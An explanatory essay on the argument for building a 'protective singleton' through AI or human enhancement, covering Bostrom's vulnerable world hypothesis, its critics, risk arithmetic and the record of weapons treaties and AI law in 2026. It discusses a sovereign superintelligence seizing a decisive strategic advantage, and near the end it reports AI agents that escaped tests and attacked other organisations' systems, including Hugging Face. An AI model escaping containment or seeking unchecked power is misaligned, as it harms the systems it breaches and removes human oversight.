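# Pursuing a Singleton Through AI or Human Enhancement as Protection Against Catastrophic Technology

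## What a singleton is and how the argument for pursuing one runs

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The world has never had one. Today's order is multipolar, meaning that independent states share the top level, and no higher body can overrule the strongest of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began using the word in this sense in the late 1990s, and some writers have since seen a singleton as a form of protection. They expect weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI) to become so destructive, and so easy to obtain, that states, markets and treaties cannot contain them. They conclude that a well-meaning group should hurry to use advanced AI or enhanced human beings to build a supreme authority that can contain them. A singleton created for that purpose is a protective singleton.

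A singleton is meant to guard against catastrophic technological risk, the chance that human-made technology kills a large part of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. This overlaps with Bostrom's older term, existential risk, which he applied in *Existential Risks* (2002) to outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. Under both definitions, a permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived it.

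### Bostrom's concept

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the set theory term for a set with one member to describe an order with a single agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach, but two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

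The forms he lists have little else in common. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a friendly superintelligent machine, an AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, provided nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Or it could be what he calls a transcending upload, a human mind that is copied onto a computer, enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then comes to dominate the world.

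The remaining forms have no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who held them would together count as an agency in Bostrom's broad sense. A moral code could also count as one if it required its followers to favour others who follow it. Once enough people had adopted the code and could detect and punish breaches, it would be in the holdouts' own interest to join.

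The idea of a singleton is wider than world government, which Bostrom treats as one type among many. A singleton may contain diverse people with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants may decide what it does. A machine singleton might stay almost invisible, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. In an early message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) had already noted that the concept does not imply unity of mind or specify any goals. All forms of singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which each party pursues its own interest and all of them end up with a result that none wanted.

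His case for a singleton rests on four such problems. Arms races are costly even when no war follows, and with future weapons they could end in extinction. A race to colonise space could use up shared resources, as the economist Robin Hanson predicted in a model of expansion without a singleton. Evolution could favour traits that nobody values, and a singleton could change which traits it favours. The last problem is extreme inequality, in which a state, an elite or one individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or seize enormous resources. That winner might well become a singleton itself, so only a singleton set up beforehand offers an advantage here, because it could share the gains more fairly. This problem is awkward for anyone who proposes to win such a lead for a good cause, because their plan differs from the danger only in who wins.

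Bostrom also warns that a singleton could be bad. When one state turns bad today, others may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, or serve as a model for its reformers, and foreign inventions filter in over time. A bad singleton would face none of these correctives, though a good one might reduce the danger by keeping a diversity of societies within it. Some singletons would also add layers of bureaucracy, whose drawbacks could outweigh the gains from coordination. Creating a singleton could be dangerous, especially if a nation or group tried to impose it by force on opponents who still had significant power. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton could also have drawbacks and risks.

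### A forecast is not a recommendation

The same note contains the singleton hypothesis, the prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. His main evidence is the long growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI might help a singleton form, while wide use of cryptography might hinder the centralised kinds. A great war could speed the process, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Once formed, a singleton with good enough security technology might last forever.

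He gives no date for any of this and offers it as opinion. The extrapolation is also loose, since the break-up of empires in the twentieth century multiplied the number of independent states even as international bodies grew.

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a singleton would be good, that one is coming anyway, and that someone should race to build it. Racing means trying to reach a powerful technology before rivals, giving up some caution to do so. In his note, Bostrom supports the claim that a singleton is coming. He qualifies the claim that it would be good, since singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he does not claim that anyone should race to build one.

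The third claim does not follow from the other two either. If a singleton will grow out of centuries of slow political union, its arrival gives nobody a reason to hurry. If the first group with a large enough lead in AI will form it, speed might decide who rules, but the case for racing also requires that this group would rule better than the likely alternatives and that its haste would not spoil the result. People who think a singleton would be good can work for one by consent, and people can favour a race without wanting a singleton. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 case for fierce American competition to stay ahead in AI. He feared that a rival's superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he wanted a lead that the United States could use partly for safety work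 and then to negotiate an international safety regime. His argument does not depend on world rule being desirable.

### The argument in six premises

Torres (2019) gives a short, early version of the protective argument in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*. Dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, are giving people outside government unprecedented offensive power. Some scholars have responded that states should become a little less liberal and monitor their citizens on a large scale. Torres replies that the same spread of power is eroding states' ability to enforce the law at all, so the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence under a new social contract. He therefore advises giving priority to the control problem, the task of ensuring that such a machine benefits humanity, but does not call for reaching a singleton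 quickly.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, set the threshold at the median human, whereas Rendall and colleagues set it at the most competent. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is wide enough that a group might build AGI and still be far from able to protect the world with it. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Human enhancement is the use of technology, such as neural implants, to raise intelligence, moral capacity or other traits above their normal range.

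With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Technology puts catastrophe within reach of more and more actors.
2. Existing institutions, even reformed ones, will not prevent it in time.
3. A singleton would prevent it.
4. A well-meaning group can create a singleton before anyone else does, through AI or human enhancement.
5. That singleton would stay under control and be benign.
6. The attempt adds less risk than it removes.

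The second premise depends heavily on the words "in time". In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could speed up change so much that the world would have to meet great challenges far faster than human institutions were designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. They also argue that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these challenges, but that others will arrive before it does. This limits the third premise, because a singleton cannot prevent a catastrophe that happens before it is formed.

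The third premise is not true by definition, although it looks that way. *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, a survey of proposals, credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the idea of a beneficial superintelligence, which it describes as able to stop any other existential risk. It is less clear whether an ordinary world government could do as much. The forum post *Singleton* argues that one would ease most of the large dangers by reducing the risk of nuclear war, allowing a single global strategy against pandemics, and making workable rules for synthetic biology and AI at least conceivable. A commenter objected that wars between states would return as secession, revolt and terrorism, and that governments already mishandle foreseeable disasters such as earthquakes along known faults. The reply was that many countries look after their forests decently, while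 fishing, which needs international agreement, has done extreme damage. Another commenter was not persuaded, because a government can divide a forest into plots and hold one company responsible for each, but it cannot do that with fish.

Bostrom's definition resolves part of this dispute. A world government that rebels could break up would lack the first of the two powers he requires, so it would not be a singleton. But an authority that nobody can overthrow might still fail to find the one laboratory growing a lethal virus, or might not try to. The third premise requires an agency with the skill and the will to prevent catastrophe, and a singleton might lack one or both.

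To satisfy the fourth premise, the group would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, names four kinds of strategy that could plausibly end the danger from a very rapid rise in AI capability: international coordination, a sovereign AI that acts on its own authority, an AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage. The protective argument relies on the last three, while international coordination remains an option for anyone who rejects premise 2.

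Premise 5 requires that the machine or the enhanced people hold the intended goals, and that the group that made them remain well-meaning after it has won. Rendall and colleagues explain that the first condition is difficult to meet with a machine because training rewards a system for what it does, while why it does so is largely unknown, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour until circumstances change.

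### Weighing the attempt

Premise 6 is a comparison, and a formula shows what it compares. Let q be the chance that the attempt yields a controlled, benign singleton. Let s be the chance of avoiding catastrophe under that singleton, f the chance of avoiding it if the attempt fails, and i the chance of avoiding it under existing and reformed institutions with no attempt at all. All the chances cover the same stretch of time. The attempt is better only if

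q·s + (1 − q)·f > i.

According to the first two premises, i is low, and according to the third, s is high. Premises 4 and 5 together determine q, the chance of getting there first multiplied by the chance that the result is then controlled and benign.

*Singleton* proposes a modest standard for "benign", under which a world regime is acceptable if it is at least as good as any developed democracy of today. The post then weighs the existential risk that a singleton removes against the risk of tyranny that it brings, which is close to the comparison here. It adds that showing a transparent world government is safer than a secretive one does not show that either is worth having, because transparency affects that decision only if it raises the total from below i to above it. One commenter thought this overstated, since anyone who is going to push for a singleton regardless has good reason to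 prefer the better design.

If, to use invented numbers, q = 0.3, s = 0.95 and f = 0.4, then success contributes 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and failure 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so the attempt offers a 0.565 chance of avoiding catastrophe. It is better than relying on institutions alone only if i is below 0.565. Rearranging the inequality shows that, when s is greater than f, the attempt is justified only if q exceeds (i − f)/(s − f). With the same s and f, q would have to exceed roughly 0.55 if institutions alone offered a 0.7 chance, and about 0.18 if they offered 0.5.

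The term most easily overlooked is f, which the attempt itself can lower. Failure includes an AI that nobody controls, a tyranny run by the winners, victory for a rival whom the attempt provoked into hurrying, and a war to stop the project. If f in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2, with q and s unchanged, the total drops to 0.425. Much of the strategy's appeal rests on assuming that a failed attempt would leave the world as it would otherwise have been. In that case f would equal i, and any chance of success, however small, would justify trying as long as s was higher than i. The attempt could in principle raise f, for example if the project published safety research that other developers then used, though a project in a race has reasons to keep its work secret.

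The formula also counts all catastrophes as equally bad, so anyone who considers endless tyranny worse than extinction would have to account for how bad each outcome is as well as how likely it is.

The remaining term, i, has to include any reforms states would make under pressure, so it can't be estimated from the present world's safety record alone. It also has to include the chance that some other group races for control if this one holds back, which advocates of the strategy can fairly say lowers i. How low i is depends mostly on what institutions can do about dangerous technology, and the case for a protective singleton starts from the view that they can do very little.

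## Why existing institutions are said to be unable to contain dangerous technology

Writers who think today's institutions cannot contain dangerous technology disagree about why. Bostrom points to gaps in policing and in cooperation between states. Torres thinks states are losing their power over armed individuals, and the essayist Scott Alexander blames competition. Unlike Bostrom, Torres and Alexander conclude that the world needs a superintelligent ruler.

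### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the lack of a black ball so far to luck rather than careful policy, and notes that a technology cannot be un-invented.

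Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to explain what he means by luck. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. He imagines a history in which a battery, some metal and some glass were enough. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but the physicists it shut out would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have found the method. It could not have confiscated the materials, because they are everywhere. In his optimistic version of this history, people abandon the cities, give up glass and electricity, and live under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic version, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

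The vulnerable world hypothesis says that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

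- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varying motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

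In such a world, destruction can become too easy, as in the story of the simple bomb. Whether it is too easy depends on how much damage each attack could do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Danger can also come from ordinary motives. The Cold War became more stable once both superpowers had weapons, such as missiles on submarines, that would survive a first strike. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first could have expected fairly little damage in return, and mutual fear might have led to war. Millions of people can also each do slight damage for private gain, as when they burn fossil fuels. Their combined emissions would threaten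 civilisation if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is.

The remaining danger is an unforeseen accident. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Earlier scientists had also calculated whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right that it could not.

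Bostrom considers most remedies only partial. Halting all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails when someone else makes the same discovery, and the threat of punishment does not stop people who will accept any consequences. He concludes that protecting the world from most black balls would require both preventive policing, to stop individuals and small groups before they act, and effective global governance, to hold states to agreements they have strong reasons to break. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, every state would have to take part in the policing.

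He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Such a system would take years to build, and international agreements can take decades, but warning of a disaster might come only days or hours ahead. He therefore doubts that these measures can wait until the danger is visible.

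Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is not. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots and that a captured world government could end political progress, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

### How small risks accumulate

Much of the case depends on how small risks accumulate. If a catastrophe has n independent chances to occur, each with probability p, the chance of avoiding it every time is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same formula applies to people. If a million actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. The chance of catastrophe is about 63% in both examples because n times p is 1 in each.

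The results assume that the annual risk stays constant, as it might if nobody learned from near misses. If the risk started at 1% and precautions cut it by a twentieth every year, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 82%, however long the world lasted. Uncertainty about the rate matters too. Someone who thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be zero or 2% expects a 1% risk on average, but should put the chance of surviving a century at about 57%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no danger at all.

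The assumption of independence matters even more when the formula counts people. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that some deadly method works, and each of the million actors has a one-in-100,000 chance of using it if it does. Each actor's overall chance is still one in a million, but the chance of catastrophe is about 10%, rather than the 63% it would be if the actors' chances were independent. The simple model can also understate the risk, because the number of capable people may grow and one attack may give others the idea.

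Bostrom sets such a high standard for the police because of the same arithmetic. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss more than 80.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual, meaning the people who would cause mass destruction if they could, would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or ten thousand, so he gives each power of ten in that range roughly equal probability. Halving the residual lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 7.5% of the four-power range. By the same reasoning, stopping nine in ten of these people would remove only about a quarter of the risk.

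### Is the world vulnerable?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously but finds several problems with it. He calls simple, cheap and almost ungovernable methods of mass destruction "recipes for ruin". He contrasts Bostrom's view with a Friendly World Hypothesis, under which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with today's weak governance. Many positions lie between the two, and he complains that many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly one without arguing for it.

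He also points out that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that could ever exist, far more than anyone can explore. Even if a cheap invention wiped out humanity tomorrow, that would not show the outcome had been nearly inevitable. What people know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible.

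Nielsen argues that ruin could be easy to cause even though it has not happened by chance, because chance explores only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand the science can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they understood the chemistry, they might use a little oxygen and a strong spark to start one that spread across the planet, since burning magnesium can draw oxygen out of carbon dioxide. He admits that he has not done the detailed calculations.

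The urn metaphor is misleading in one respect, because a ball may have no fixed colour. Nielsen (2024) explains in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the danger of an invention depends on its surroundings and on what people invented before it. A germ that devastates one population may do little harm to another that has immunity, and a missile shield matters more if it comes before the missiles. Bostrom's paper anticipates part of this objection, since he wants protective inventions to arrive before the dangers they guard against. Nielsen's criticism weakens the metaphor more than the warning, because he also expects that under present institutions someone will eventually discover a recipe for ruin, and he allows that some such recipes might be nearly impossible to defend against in any surroundings.

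Destructive means have spread further than attempts to use them, which is somewhat reassuring. Bostrom notes that during the Cold War more officers were physically able to launch nuclear weapons than were authorized to, yet nobody has used such a weapon in war since 1945. But armed forces select and supervise these officers, and even a long record of restraint cannot rule out a very low rate of attack. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if none of n people has acted, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million would therefore require three million people with the means of mass destruction, none of whom had tried to use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda have also tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

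### States that cannot enforce their laws

Torres rejects surveillance as a defence against heavily armed individuals because states are losing the power to act on what they learn, so a government could lose control over its citizens even as it learned more about them. A supersingleton, run by a superintelligence, would avoid this problem if it stayed far stronger than any group that might resist it. Torres calls it the only plausible escape "at least from our present vantage point".

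Bostrom, by contrast, thinks states are quickly gaining the ability to monitor and perhaps control their citizens, at least in the physical world, although encryption makes the online future harder to predict. This trend can coexist with a decline in state power, because a government might see almost everything and still be too slow to stop the release of a germ. But for Torres's conclusion to hold, the decline must go so far that no reform, defence or alliance of states could make up for it, yet be slow enough for someone to build a friendly superintelligence first.

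The proposed remedy, superintelligence, would itself be the most powerful dual-use technology. Nielsen argues that its basic danger is the power it confers, whether or not it obeys. A perfectly obedient system could do immense damage if it served someone like Vladimir Putin or a group like Aum Shinrikyo. Torres's answer therefore requires both that the control problem be solved and that the right people get the system.

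### Competition as the cause

Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extends the argument to harms that nobody wants. He takes the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. He uses it for a process in which competitors give up something they value to gain an advantage, their rivals have to do the same, and everyone ends up in the same relative position but worse off.

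In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, each farm earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1. He earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same incentive to switch off, so the lake fills with waste again. Arms races work in a similar way, because a country that disarms alone risks invasion.

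Alexander thinks four things have so far kept competition from destroying everything else people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three, and he doubts that human coordination will be enough on its own. A human ruler with total power might turn out to be like Stalin. He therefore hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and is not subject to competition.

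One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that niceness could win if people were only 95% selfish. The fish farm example only partly supports this. If being 95% selfish means that a farmer values his neighbours' money 5% as much as his own, then running a filter is worth $1 to him directly and about $50 through the benefit to the others, far less than the $300 it costs. He would need to value their money about 30% as much as his own. With some 6,000 farms on the lake and the same benefit to each, however, 5% would be enough. The more people the harm affects, the less altruism is needed, provided that people care about strangers as much as neighbours. Bostrom is less hopeful, and suspects that a private gain of under 1% of income might persuade half the world to do something ruinous.

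The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader objection in *Earth*. Life has competed for four billion years without destroying all value, and he sees no proof that it will do so in future. He also argues that competition at the largest scale has been the only robust cure for systems that decay or destroy themselves, and that a single global system would have no such competition. He accepts that his descendants' values will change somewhat, and he would rather improve institutions through small trials that others can copy than gamble on an AI ruler. The history he cites is good evidence against the claim that competition always strips away everything people care about, but it is weaker evidence against the danger of black balls, because for nearly all of that time no competitor could have destroyed the rest.

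An equilibrium is a situation that nobody can improve by acting alone. Some readers told Hanson that Alexander only meant that bad equilibria are bad. Hanson replied that this point about bad equilibria does not support the AI strategy at all.

### From failing institutions to a singleton

The failure of existing institutions does not show that a singleton is needed, because a more limited authority might be enough. A regulator with power over only one lake could make every fish farm there run its filter. On a global scale, Bostrom wants institutions that can prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control the most dangerous technologies and manage the worst shared environmental problems. They would not need to make states cooperate on other matters, and national governments could do most of the policing. Such institutions could lack the control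 over taxation and territory that Bostrom includes in his definition of a singleton.

Supporters of a singleton can answer that giving a body a narrow mandate would not guarantee that its power stayed limited. To overrule a great power on that country's own security, the body would have to be stronger than the country, and little would then stop it from going beyond its mandate. Bostrom says that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency would suffice.

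Some dangers can be addressed without a global authority. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everyone could buy a synthesis machine, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous germs. These measures would cover only some black balls, perhaps for a limited time, but protective technology may improve in the meantime. Supporters of a singleton therefore have to show that the remaining danger is still too great.

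A singleton would not remove all the danger. In Bostrom's pure case of accident, even perfectly coordinated people would choose to use the technology because they had misjudged its risk. A single authority could make the same mistake for the whole world at once. Bostrom adds that better policing or global governance might in theory increase some vulnerabilities, and that heavy surveillance could drive a few more people into the "apocalyptic residual", those who would act to destroy civilization. His possible real examples of a vulnerable world include a race to superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe AI or give way to a less careful rival. A group racing to build a protective singleton could therefore create the kind of danger it wants to prevent.

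If a singleton had a 0.2% annual chance of catastrophe, the world would have about an 82% chance of lasting a century under it. If existing institutions carried a 1% annual risk, and a failed attempt to create the singleton were itself a catastrophe, the attempt would be worth making over a century if its chance of failure were below about 55%. If reforms halved the institutional risk to 0.5%, that limit would fall to about 26%. Over a thousand years, with the institutional risk still at 0.5%, the limit would rise to about 95%. The acceptable chance of failure rises with the length of the period only because the model assumes that institutions would not improve.

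## How institutions have performed, from weapons treaties to AI rules in 2026

Premise 2 of the protective argument holds that existing institutions, even reformed ones, will not prevent a technological catastrophe in time. States have a long but mixed record of controlling dangerous technologies and diseases. They wiped out smallpox and have almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But they failed for nearly two decades to stop the largest biological weapons programme in history, which was run by a sponsor of the ban on such weapons.

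### Four attempts at control

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and at about the same time set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Western governments suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

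Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the late 1990s negotiating rules for declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. In 2006 the members created a support unit with three staff, which has since grown to four. The ban has probably discouraged some governments, and none now openly claims a right to biological weapons. But the lack of a biological catastrophe is weak evidence that enforcement works, because the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme for years without facing any enforcement.

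The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has a better record. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The treaty lets the first five keep their weapons for the time being and bars its other members from acquiring any. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from declared sites. Iraq exploited the focus on declared sites to run a secret weapons programme until the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The agency then gained wider rights of access, though only in states that accept them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

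The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason so few states have nuclear weapons. American security guarantees gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped to end programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Bomb material is also hard to make, a lucky fact that Bostrom removes in his thought experiment about a simple bomb. The treaty has done far more to limit the number of nuclear-armed states than to reduce the danger from their roughly 12,000 warheads.

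The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The first version of the protocol aimed only to halve CFC use. Later amendments required countries to end it, a fund paid poorer countries to switch, and limits on trade with non-members made it costly to stay out. Every state has joined, and nearly 99% of the substances the protocol covers have been phased out. Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions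 then fell.

The World Health Organization eradicated smallpox through a campaign rather than a ban. When it stepped up its efforts in 1967, the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. Health workers searched for cases, offered rewards for reports and vaccinated the people around each outbreak. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and independent commissions checked the evidence before the organisation declared the disease gone in 1980.

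| Regime | Aim | Means of checking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | No germs or toxins as weapons | None beyond complaints and voluntary reports | A huge secret Soviet programme until about 1992 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No new nuclear states | Inspection of declared sites, later widened in some states | Nine nuclear states, against a feared 15 to 25 |
| Montreal Protocol | An end to ozone-destroying chemicals | National reports and measurements of the air | Nearly 99% phased out |
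| Smallpox eradication | No more cases | Searches for cases and independent commissions | No natural infection since 1977 |

In the two clear successes, smallpox eradication and the phase-out of CFCs, failure was easy to see. Smallpox causes an unmistakable rash, and a banned gas can be detected in the atmosphere whoever released it. There was also little to gain from cheating, since companies soon had substitutes for CFCs and no country benefited from keeping smallpox. The countries that found it hardest to comply got money, vaccine or expert help. Countries have far more to gain from nuclear weapons, but reactors and enrichment plants are large and few enough to inspect. Germ weapons are harder to inspect for because they can be made in a laboratory that looks like any other.

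The Soviet Union's conduct supports this explanation. It proposed the smallpox eradication campaign in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine during the Cold War. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, it also mass-produced smallpox virus as a weapon. The same government that cooperated when doing so was visible and required little sacrifice also cheated when it expected a military advantage and nobody could check.

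Advanced AI shares features with both kinds of weapon. Training the largest models takes scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could measure, though the proposed verification methods are mostly untried. It is much harder for outsiders to see what a developer does with the chips, and developers may expect an enormous reward for succeeding first.

### AI law in Europe and the United States

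The European Union has the strongest binding powers so far. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). That month it asked all the main AI companies how they secure their models and how they use outside experts to test them. All of them answered, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (Diário de Notícias). On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

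The Commission still depends heavily on what the companies tell it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, acknowledged in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. She explained that the Commission always starts with requests for information and may then open formal investigations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the law covers this kind of incident.

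Europe moved faster against a harm with identifiable victims. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Commission sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about such apps the same day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

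In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also addresses the safety of advanced models. As State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, California's SB 813 would have state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give developers who pass some protection in lawsuits. Private certifiers could hire experts faster than a government office, but they might compete for clients by being lenient.

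State laws can be weakened too. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes this as part of a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws without a statute. Congress had refused to help, with the Senate voting 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

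The White House preferred to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed a one-page accord. Each company promised to control what its models can do during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent board committee enforce repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The government has also kept some pressure on AI companies through the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, which is investigating several of them under existing law.

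The accord became more specific over the next two months. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. Nobody has yet said what happens to a company that misses a date or fails an audit.

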